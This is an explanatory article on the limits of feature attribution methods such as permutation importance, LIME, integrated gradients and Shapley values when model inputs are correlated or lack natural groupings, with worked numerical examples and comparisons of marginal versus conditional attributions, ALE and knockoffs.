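# Limits of Feature Attribution When Inputs Are Correlated or Have No Natural Grouping

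## What does a feature attribution measure, and where does correlation enter?

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model by giving each of its inputs a number. The model is a function $f$ that turns a list of input values into an output. Its inputs are called features, and a feature might be a borrower's income, one pixel of a photograph, or a word in an email. The output for a given list of values is a prediction, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A feature's attribution is the number that expresses how much the feature contributed to the prediction, and it can be negative.

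In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, each feature has a single coefficient that a reader can inspect directly. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees perform too many operations to inspect this way, so researchers turned to attribution methods that work on more complicated models (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*).

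A local attribution explains one prediction, such as why an applicant got a particular score, while a global attribution describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. An attribution can divide up either the model's output or its accuracy, and the two can give opposite answers. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a model on twenty features of pure noise to predict a target that was also noise. A measure based on accuracy on fresh data correctly showed that every feature was irrelevant, since none of them helped, and a measure based on the model's output correctly showed which features the overfitted model was using.

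### The main methods

Permutation importance is a global method based on accuracy. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the rows of a dataset, which breaks that feature's link to the outcome, and records how much the model's error grows. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) traces the idea to Breiman in 2001 and the version that works for any model to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici in 2019.

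*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a local method, which means it explains one prediction at a time. LIME generates many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. LIME alters text by deleting words and images by greying out patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In one of the paper's tests, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

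Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which measures the effect of a tiny change in that input. The best known, Integrated Gradients, averages this derivative along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the feature's change between the two. The resulting attributions depend heavily on the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each feature receives ½. With (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1.

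Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) grouped earlier uses of Shapley values in machine learning with LIME and several other methods under the name SHAP, now the usual label for Shapley values applied to a model's predictions. Most of the literature on correlated features concerns Shapley values, but nearly all the alternatives share one of their difficulties.

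### What does the model output when a feature is absent?

Most models need a value for every input, so measuring a feature's contribution by removing it means replacing its value with another.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 attribution and feature-selection methods and found that all of them simulate removing features. The methods differ in how they replace the removed features, which model behaviour they track and how they summarise the results. Some replace a feature with zero. LIME replaces parts of an image with grey, while other methods blur them, which removes fine detail but leaves large objects such as mountains visible. Permutation importance uses a value from another row. A few methods retrain the model without the feature, so the explanation is partly about a different model. Gradient methods mostly fall outside this scheme, although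 making tiny changes to a feature, as they do, is related to removing it.

A fixed filler is simple but often arbitrary. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has gender among its inputs. With zero as the filler, a man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if the model is recoded so that men are 1, although every prediction stays the same. Most Shapley methods avoid this particular problem by averaging over many plausible fillers.

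Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let a coalition $S$ be the subset treated as known. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Thus $v(N)$ is the prediction $f(x)$, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the model's average output. For any other coalition, $v(S)$ depends on how the analyst fills in the absent features.

### The Shapley value

Chen and colleagues explain the formula through a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on which employees $S$ come to work. An employee's marginal contribution is the profit with that person minus the profit without, and it varies with who else is there. The Shapley value averages it:

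$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ are revealed before feature $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties, which the literature calls axioms:

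- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the whole amount, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- **Symmetry:** if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
- **Null player:** if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- **Linearity:** for two value functions $v$ and $w$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$, $\phi_i(av + bw) = a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w)$.

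The core of the proof is short. Consider a game in which some team $T$ earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Outsiders are null players and get 0; the members are interchangeable, so efficiency gives each of them $1/|T|$. Every value function with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ is a weighted sum of such games, and linearity then fixes the rest. (Subtracting a constant from $v$ to make $v(\varnothing)$ zero leaves all the differences in the formula alone.)

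Here is a small case with invented numbers. A lender's model estimates the risk of default, in percent, from two yes/no features: $x_1 = 1$ if the applicant missed a payment last year, and $x_2 = 1$ if the applicant has high debts. The model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 10 + 20x_1 + 10x_2 + 40x_1x_2.$$

Half of all applicants have missed a payment, half have high debts, and the two are independent. The model outputs 10 for applicants with neither, 30 for those with only a missed payment, 20 for those with only high debts, and 80 for those with both. The task is to explain the output of 80.

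With nothing known, the expected output is the average of all four: $v(\varnothing) = 35$. If only the missed payment is known, the debts are high or low with equal chance, so $v(\{1\}) = (30 + 80)/2 = 55$. If only the debts are known, $v(\{2\}) = (20 + 80)/2 = 50$. And $v(\{1,2\}) = 80$. With two features both weights in the formula are ½:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(55 - 35) + \tfrac12(80 - 50) = 25$$

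$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(50 - 35) + \tfrac12(80 - 55) = 20$$

The missed payment accounts for 25 points and the debts for 20, which together make up the 45-point gap between this applicant's 80 and the average of 35.

Without the term $40x_1x_2$, the model is linear. If the features of a linear model are independent, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). The attribution is therefore $20 \times (1 - 0.5) = 10$ for the missed payment and $10 \times (1 - 0.5) = 5$ for the debts.

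The axioms do not supply $v$. Chen and colleagues stress that the four properties hold relative to the game, which the analyst builds from the model. In particular, a "null player" is a feature that never changes $v$, which is not necessarily the same as a feature the model ignores.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Two value functions dominate. Write $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the absent features, now treated as random. The marginal value function draws the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones:

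$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional value function draws them from cases that agree with what is known:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". If the absent features are independent of the known ones, learning $x_S$ does not change the distribution of $X_{\bar S}$. Both formulas then average the same function over the same distribution, so they give the same value for every coalition and the same Shapley values. This is why the version did not need to be specified in the lender example.

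When features are correlated, the marginal and conditional functions can give different attributions. In the simple model $10 + 20x_1 + 10x_2$, suppose that 80% of applicants who missed a payment also have high debts, and 80% of those with high debts also missed a payment, while each mark remains as common as before. When only the missed payment is known, the marginal function still uses a probability of 0.5 for high debts, so $v(\{1\}) = 35$. The conditional function uses 0.8, so $v(\{1\}) = 38$. When only the high debts are known, $v(\{2\})$ is 30 under the marginal function and 36 under the conditional one. The average (25) and the prediction (40) are the same under both, but the attributions to the missed payment and the high debts are 10 and 5 under the marginal function, and 8.5 and 6.5 under the conditional one.

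Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with the conditional function, then assumed independence to make the computation manageable, which turns it into the marginal one. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, default to the marginal function. Researchers still dispute which is preferable, though *MCIR* (2026) points out that the two estimate different quantities, so their results can differ without either having failed.

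### Correlation, dependence and interaction

The usual correlation coefficient measures only linear dependence. Let $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let $Y = X^2$. Their correlation is zero, even though $X$ determines $Y$. The conditional value function is affected by any form of dependence, so the two value functions can differ even when all the correlation coefficients are close to zero. Molnar and colleagues recommended in 2020 that analysts use at least one measure that also detects non-linear dependence.

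Interaction is a separate matter, and the two are easy to confuse. Dependence is a relation between features in the data, and it exists before anyone trains a model. Interaction is a property of the model: the effect of one feature on the output varies with the value of another, as with the 40 extra points for applicants who have both marks. Some papers use one word for both. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, speak of interaction "in the data" and "in the model", and *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes "redundant" from "synergistic" interactions. The lender example keeps them apart:

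| Model | Features | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Independent | 10 and 5 | 10 and 5 |
| No interaction | Dependent | 10 and 5 | 8.5 and 6.5 |
| Interaction | Independent | 25 and 20 | 25 and 20 |
| Interaction | Dependent | 22 and 17 | 20.5 and 18.5 |

(In the bottom row the totals shrink because the average output rises to 41 when the two marks tend to occur together.)

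Interactions between features also complicate attribution, even when the features are independent. Sivill and Flach consider $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where the features are independent and have mean zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), each feature receives an attribution of 1, but setting $X_2$ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting $X_1$ to zero lowers it by only 1.

### Features with and without natural groups

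When several features carry much the same information, one response is to give them a joint attribution, which requires deciding which features belong together. Sometimes this is easy. A dataset on credit card clients at the UCI Machine Learning Repository records each client's monthly bills from April to September 2005, and most people would call these six features one thing, the client's recent bills. Another common case is a category encoded as several columns. A model cannot multiply "married" by a weight, so the analyst splits marital status into yes/no columns, exactly one of which is 1 for each person. These columns belong together because changing only one would give a person two marital statuses or none.

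Such a grouping is natural in the sense that someone who knows the data could write it down before seeing the model. It can also cover many features. Molnar and colleagues describe a study of smartphone use and personality in which researchers sorted 1,821 features into categories such as app usage and music consumption. But there may be more than one sensible grouping. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, propose grouping features either by what they mean or by how strongly they depend on each other, and add that there is no gold standard. A different grouping defines a different game, and Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, warn against comparing scores across groupings.

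In other data, the inputs have no natural grouping that can be fixed in advance. The pixel in row 40, column 12 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next. It nearly always resembles its neighbours, but no fixed set of pixels corresponds to an object, so software has to find Ribeiro and colleagues' patches of similar pixels separately for each image. A similar problem arises when a model predicts disease from the activity of thousands of genes. Many of the readings rise and fall together, and although biologists sort genes into pathways, one gene often belongs to several.

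## What goes wrong when a feature is varied as if it were independent of the others?

Suppose a hospital's records include each patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. An analyst who wants the permutation importance of pregnancy shuffles that column and leaves the others alone, after which men are as likely to be pregnant as women. The model then has to make predictions for pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, use this case to explain why shuffling can mislead when features depend on each other. (A 2021 version of the paper, with Zhou as a third author, has the title *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.)

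Training doesn't constrain a model's output where the data has no rows. There the model extrapolates, and its output depends on how that type of model continues beyond the data. Varying one feature independently of the others can create impossible rows, and errors on these rows count as much as errors on any others. The importance score therefore depends partly on outputs that the data never determined.

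When a feature is scored by shuffling it, the score can differ widely between models that fit the data equally well. Let the outcome $y$ equal $x_1$, let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, and let both have variance 1. Every model of the form $f = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$ then predicts perfectly, whatever the number $c$, because $x_1 - x_2$ is zero in every row. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error from zero to $2(1+c)^2$, and shuffling $x_2$ raises it to $2c^2$. The two scores are therefore 2 and 0 when $c = 0$, but 32 and 18 when $c = 3$.

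Impossible rows are also common when features are shuffled in scientific data, because researchers often compute some features from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from telescopes that detect gamma rays by the flashes of light the rays cause in the air. One feature is the logarithm of a flash's total brightness divided by its width times its length. Shuffling the width alone produces records in which this feature no longer matches the width.

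### An experiment with a known ranking

To see how far the scores can stray, Hooker and Mentch generated data in 2019 from a formula with ten features:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}$$

Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so the coefficients give the correct ranking. All the features are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are linked by a Gaussian copula. This method draws correlated values from normal distributions, then transforms each variable to have the desired distribution, which here is uniform.

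In one experiment, a linear model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network with 20 hidden units were trained on 2,000 rows, and this was repeated 50 times. With no correlation, all three models gave the correct ranking. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and frequently above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear model's ranking stayed correct.

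A second test lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8. In small datasets, even a weak correlation made the pair rank above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. More data corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong the pair still ranked too high with 5,000 rows.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the main test in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and found the inflation only in the forest. Their network's scores for the correlated pair stayed close to those for independent features, so the inflation depends on the particular network as well as on the data.

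### Why the linear model escapes

In a linear model, changing $x_j$ changes the prediction by $\beta_j$ times the size of the change, whatever the values of the other features. Shuffling $x_j$ therefore raises the mean squared error by $2\beta_j^2$ times the variance of $x_j$ on average, however correlated the features are. The model still extrapolates, but it does so correctly here because the true relation is also linear. The data must also be sufficient to determine the coefficients, which they are at a correlation of 0.9 with 2,000 rows but not when features are exact copies, as the example with $c$ showed.

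A decision tree cuts the space of features into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each box. Hooker and Mentch give an example where the outcome is $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$ and an irrelevant feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The training rows lie along a diagonal band, from low values of both features to high values of both. If a row at the low end is given a high $x_2$, it lands in an empty corner, and any box that covers the corner gets its training rows from some part of the band. Some trees use rows with low values and predict well, but others use rows with high values and predict far too high an outcome. The forest averages the trees, so its prediction rises even though $x_1$ has not changed, and $x_2$ appears to matter.

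Neural networks go wrong less predictably. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on such data and found that their outputs differed widely from one another outside the band. This variation increases the error after shuffling, which makes the feature seem more important.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) measured how much such scores vary across 100 networks, each trained on a separate sample of 200 rows. The two features were nearly equal, and the response was $y = x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise. Both features should score about 0.3. In one network, global scores based on marginal Shapley values were 0.689 for $x_1$ and 0.005 for $x_2$, even though the networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed.

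Adding interaction terms can remove the linear model's protection. On 506 Boston-area housing records, a linear regression with a term for every pair of features predicted best of the three models Borgonovo and colleagues examined. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the regression's mean squared error by about 220. Always guessing the average house value would give an error of only 84, the variance of the values, so the regression did far worse than that on the shuffled rows.

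### Other methods with the same fault

Marginal Shapley values combine the known features of one case with values from other rows for the absent features, which produces the same kind of impossible record. Borgonovo and colleagues traced this for one house in the Boston data, which had a value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars). Its property tax rate received an attribution of 448, and one of the predictions used to calculate that attribution was about −1,000, or minus one million dollars. Conditional Shapley values avoid such records but raise other difficulties.

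Partial dependence plots show how a model's average output changes with one feature. The analyst sets the feature to the same value in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, fitted a large decision tree to $y = x_1 + x_2^2$ with two nearly equal features. At low values of $x_1$ the plot was much too high, because the average included the tree's outputs for rows with low $x_1$ and high $x_2$, which do not occur. Individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate curve for each row, use the same artificial rows.

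LIME and gradient methods are less exposed to this problem, and Hooker and Mentch exempt both because these methods evaluate the model close to actual data. The exemption is better justified for gradients than for LIME, whose altered copies can differ a good deal from the original. A photograph with half its patches grey, for example, resembles little in the training data. But methods that stay close to the data can miss what the model does elsewhere. If a model's output jumps at a threshold far from every row of data, its gradient is small at every row, and the attributions miss the jump. A model's builder can also make explanations deliberately misleading by giving the model harmless-looking outputs on artificial inputs, without changing its predictions for real cases.

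### Shuffling within limits

One way to avoid implausible combinations of feature values is to shuffle a feature only among rows that are otherwise similar. Strobl and colleagues proposed this for random forests in 2008. Their method sorts rows into bins by the features that correlate with the one under study, then shuffles within each bin. With many correlated features, however, the bins must be wide to contain enough rows, and shuffling within wide bins produces implausible combinations again.

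Another approach splits a feature into a part that the other features predict and a remainder, the residual, and shuffles only the residual. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici described this in 2019. The new rows lie closer to the real ones, but some still fall outside the possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues fix this by changing the scale first:

1. Convert every feature to a bell-curve scale by rank, so that its median becomes 0 and its lowest value becomes the lowest on the new scale.
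2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others on this scale, with a flexible regression, and subtract the prediction from the actual value to get each row's residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale by rank.
5. Run the model on the new rows and record how much its error grows.

The last conversion keeps every new value within the range of the observed ones. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that if a Gaussian copula describes the features, the new rows follow the same distribution as the originals. This holds because the residuals then have the same spread everywhere, so any row could have had any residual. With other kinds of dependence, the result can fail. For example, if incomes vary more among older people even on the new scale, shuffling the residuals gives some young people deviations that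 only older people have.

On the ten-feature test, which uses a Gaussian copula, the method brought the scores for the linear model and the network close to the correct values, while the forest's scores varied more. In the Boston data, the score for large-lot zoning fell from about 220 to 0.72. The network was less affected, though its unrestricted score for highway access was about four times the restricted one. The random forest's scores changed little.

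Knockoffs, a related device, are artificial copies of features, generated without using the outcome. Each copy has the same statistical relations to the other features as its original, so it can replace the original without creating strange rows. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select relevant features while limiting the share of false discoveries. Generating them requires a good description of how the features depend on each other. They did less well on the Boston data, where the zoning score remained at 54 even after the same change of scale.

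### Dropping a feature and retraining

Removing a column and training a new model avoids artificial rows. The feature's importance is how much the new model's error exceeds the old one's. This requires training another model for every feature, which takes a lot of compute for large models. A variant shuffles the column before retraining, so both models have the same number of inputs and are easier to compare.

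Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) provide software for all these measures in *xplainfi* and demonstrate it on random forests. In their example, the outcome is $2x_1 + x_3$ plus a little noise. Another feature, $x_2$, does not affect the outcome but has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$.

| Feature | Free shuffling | Knockoffs | Dropping and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (coefficient 2) | 6.67 | 3.06 | 0.75 |
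| $x_2$ (coefficient 0) | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| $x_3$ (coefficient 1) | 1.82 | 1.87 | 0.50 |

The retraining scores are on a different scale, so scores are best compared within a column. Free shuffling gives the irrelevant $x_2$ a small score, which the other two methods nearly eliminate. But those methods also reduce the ratio of $x_1$'s score to $x_3$'s from almost 4 to about 1.5, even though $x_1$ does affect the outcome and its coefficient is twice that of $x_3$.

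### What restricted shuffling measures

That reduction occurs because these methods measure the information unique to a feature. Restricted shuffling changes only the part of the feature that the others cannot predict. Retraining has much the same effect, because the new model recovers the shared information from the remaining columns. Hooker and Mentch proved in 2019 that the two approaches agree for linear models, apart from a factor of 2.

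Zhu and Apley consider a linear model whose features have variance 1, with two of them correlated at $\rho$. They show that a correlated feature with coefficient $\beta$ scores $2\beta^2$ under free shuffling and $2\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$ under restricted shuffling. With a coefficient of 1, the restricted score falls from 2 at zero correlation to 0.38 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99. If the two features are duplicates, each gets a restricted score of zero, however heavily the model relies on them. Correlation also lowers the restricted score in the ten-feature test. At a correlation of 0.9, the correct score is 0.033 for $x_1$ and 0.044 for $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large.

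Hooker and Mentch accept this loss in order to avoid extrapolation. Zhu and Apley consider it just as serious a fault, since a reader may conclude that the model hardly uses a feature it depends on. Much depends on what the score is for. A low restricted score is appropriate for someone deciding whether to stop collecting one column. In the bike-rental data that Hooker and Mentch analysed, temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling and low after retraining, probably because the dataset also records how warm the day felt. It may be possible to drop either temperature column, but not necessarily both. If $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the two have a correlation of 0.9, dropping one and retraining raises the mean squared error by only 0.19, while dropping both raises it by 3.8. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend also testing pairs of features together.

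### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) suit someone who wants to know how the model uses each feature, because they avoid both artificial rows far from the data and low scores for duplicate features. Apley introduced them in 2016 as a replacement for partial dependence plots. The method divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each row in an interval, it computes the model's output with the feature set to the interval's upper end and then to its lower end, with the row's other features unchanged, and subtracts the second output from the first. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right to produce a curve.

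Each row moves only a short distance, so it stays near the data. Taking differences also cancels the effects of the other features. In the model $x_1 + x_2^2$, for instance, moving $x_1$ from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the output by 0.1 whatever $x_2$ is. Averaging the predictions for rows with similar $x_1$ would also avoid extrapolation, but the resulting curve would mix in the effect of $x_2$, which rises with $x_1$.

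Zhu and Apley use the variance of the curve as an importance score. For the linear model above, the score is $\beta^2$ at every correlation. To include interactions, they join the individual differences into many curves across the feature's range, instead of averaging them first, and take the variance over all the curves. They tested this on 10,000 rows with a network, a forest and boosted trees, which were about equally accurate. The ALE scores ranked the features in nearly the same order for all three models, with the two interacting features ahead of the third. Marginal Shapley values ranked the third feature first in the forest and last of the three in the network. The ALE scores took at most a few seconds per feature, compared with 12 to 40 minutes for the Shapley values.

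The result depends on how the differences are turned into a score. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two other ALE-based scores on the ten-feature test. One, which averages the squared differences, ranked the features wrongly. The other, which averages the squared slopes, gave the same score to all five features with a coefficient of 1, even though two of them are correlated.

*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence plots only for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones. Both methods can hide interactions because a single curve averages over them, as Molnar and colleagues warned in 2020. Apley's example is the model $f = x_1x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is flat at zero, and the ALE curve is $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)/2$, a parabola that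 flattens as the correlation approaches zero. (Apley's 2016 text omits the division by 2, though its own definition implies it.) Neither curve shows that the effect of $x_1$ reverses when $x_2$ changes sign; seeing this requires a plot of the two features together.

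## Should an absent feature be filled in from its marginal or its conditional distribution?

Consider the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is $r$. The average output is $v(\varnothing) = 0$. Knowing $x_1$ fixes the output, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = x_1$ under either value function. They differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal function then draws $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$, which gives $v(\{2\}) = 0$. The conditional function uses the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2$, which for normal variables is $r x_2$. The marginal attributions are therefore

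$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - 0) = x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = 0,$$

and the conditional ones are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - r x_2) = x_1 - \tfrac{r x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(r x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = \tfrac{r x_2}{2}.$$

At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $r = 0.9$, the marginal attributions are 1 and 0, and the conditional ones are 0.55 and 0.45. The conditional method therefore assigns almost half the output to a feature the model never uses. The unused feature even gets the larger attribution in absolute value whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $r x_2$, which is true of a fraction $\arcsin(r)/\pi$ of all inputs, or about 36% at this correlation.

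Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional formula for any linear model with two such features:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{r}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac{r}{2}(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1).$$

Each feature loses credit for half of the part of its own term that the other feature predicts, and gains credit for half of the part of the other's term that it predicts. Whether the resulting 0.45 is a mistake depends on what an attribution is supposed to measure.

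### Dropping a feature as an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it a mistake. They distinguish a feature of a real object from the number that goes into the program. A borrower's income and debts may influence each other in the world, but the program just receives two numbers, and anyone can change one of them and leave the other alone. In this technical sense the inputs cause the output. To find out what the known values contribute, one should set those inputs by hand and leave the others as they were. Setting one input doesn't affect the distribution of the rest, so the absent features keep their usual joint distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where $do(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets the values instead of merely observing them,

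$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why it is called "interventional". The argument requires no knowledge of how income and debts are related in the world. It also implies that researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better estimates of conditional distributions were mistaken, because the marginal value function was already the right quantity.

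Janzing and colleagues supported this with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and readings from smartphone motion sensors. They took the correct attribution to be each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and marginal Shapley values came closer to it than conditional ones. But for a linear model, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the test favors marginal values by design. Simulations by supporters of the conditional function have the opposite bias because they define the conditional values as the true attributions.

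Extrapolation is a more serious difficulty. The intervention is well defined even for impossible combinations of feature values, because the program returns an output for any numbers it receives. But critics doubt that outputs for borrowers who could not exist belong in the explanation of a real one.

### Judging the model only where there is data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead treat absent features as unknown, so $v(S)$ should be close to the prediction $f(x)$ when only the features in $S$ are known. The conditional expectation is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. In the example, someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ should guess 0.9, because guessing 0 would ignore that information. On this view, the marginal function is just an approximation that works when the features are nearly independent.

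The choice can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues applied both versions to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of related features that raised the predicted risk most in the conditional version lowered it most in the marginal version. We have no independent way to check which was right.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that models should receive the same explanation if they give the same outputs on real inputs. When features depend closely on each other, real inputs occupy only a thin region of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. Many formulas give the same outputs there. For example, when $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, the model $x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$ gives the same output for every value of $c$. Conditional attributions guarantee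 that such models receive the same explanation because they evaluate the model only on the manifold.

In a 2020 experiment, researchers trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its global marginal attribution for sex was zero. The conditional attributions of the two networks were similar. An auditor who relied on marginal attributions might have concluded that the altered network no longer treated men and women differently.

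In another test, they generated records with twenty noisy readings of one hidden yes/no quantity. In the outliers, which made up 1% of the records, the first five readings showed the opposite of the other fifteen. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give the five largest attributions to those five readings. Marginal attributions failed to do this in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. Conditional attributions failed far less often. The marginal calculation mixes readings from different records, and many of the mixtures contain conflicting readings, as real outliers do. The detector flags these mixtures too, which distorts the attributions.

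### The objection from unused features

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. They used Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the model kept only three of the ten features. The conditional calculation gave nonzero attributions to the other seven as well. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that in a fairness review, a conditional attribution may therefore suggest that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't. Aas and colleagues themselves wrote in an appendix that crediting a feature that has no influence on the prediction "would be very odd".

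Supporters of the conditional function can answer that a feature the model doesn't use may still carry information about the output. Frye and colleagues say that conditional attributions measure the output's dependence on this information, rather than on the feature's place in the formula. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The index still received a conditional attribution because it correlates with features that the model does use. Similarly, a conditional attribution could reveal that a lender's model relies on stand-ins for a forbidden feature, although Chen and colleagues note that an analyst could also find stand-ins by checking the correlations directly.

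Rozenfeld's objection goes further. With two features, the conditional attributions average the results of two causal assumptions, one that $x_1$ influences $x_2$ and the other that $x_2$ influences $x_1$. In the example at the start, the first assumption gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ attributions of 1 and 0. The second gives them 0.1 and 0.9, since $x_2$ then gets credit for everything it predicts. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it when features are correlated. This argument is a good reason not to read 0.45 as the effect of changing $x_2$, but it doesn't rule out reading it as a measure of information.

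### Why the axioms do not settle it

Shapley's axioms apply to the value function $v$, not to the model $f$, so they can't determine which $v$ to use. In the example, learning $x_2$ first changes the conditional $v$ from 0 to 0.9, so $x_2$ isn't a null player even though $f$ ignores it. Its attribution of 0.45 therefore doesn't violate any axiom.

Sundararajan and Najmi responded by restating the axioms as requirements on $f$. Their version of the null player axiom, called Dummy, gives zero to any feature that never changes the model's output. Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies Dummy and several other requirements together. It replaces absent features with their values in a single reference input. Averaging Baseline Shapley over references drawn from the data gives the marginal attributions, which also satisfy Dummy. So axioms about $f$ favour the marginal distribution, but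 only for someone who already accepts Dummy.

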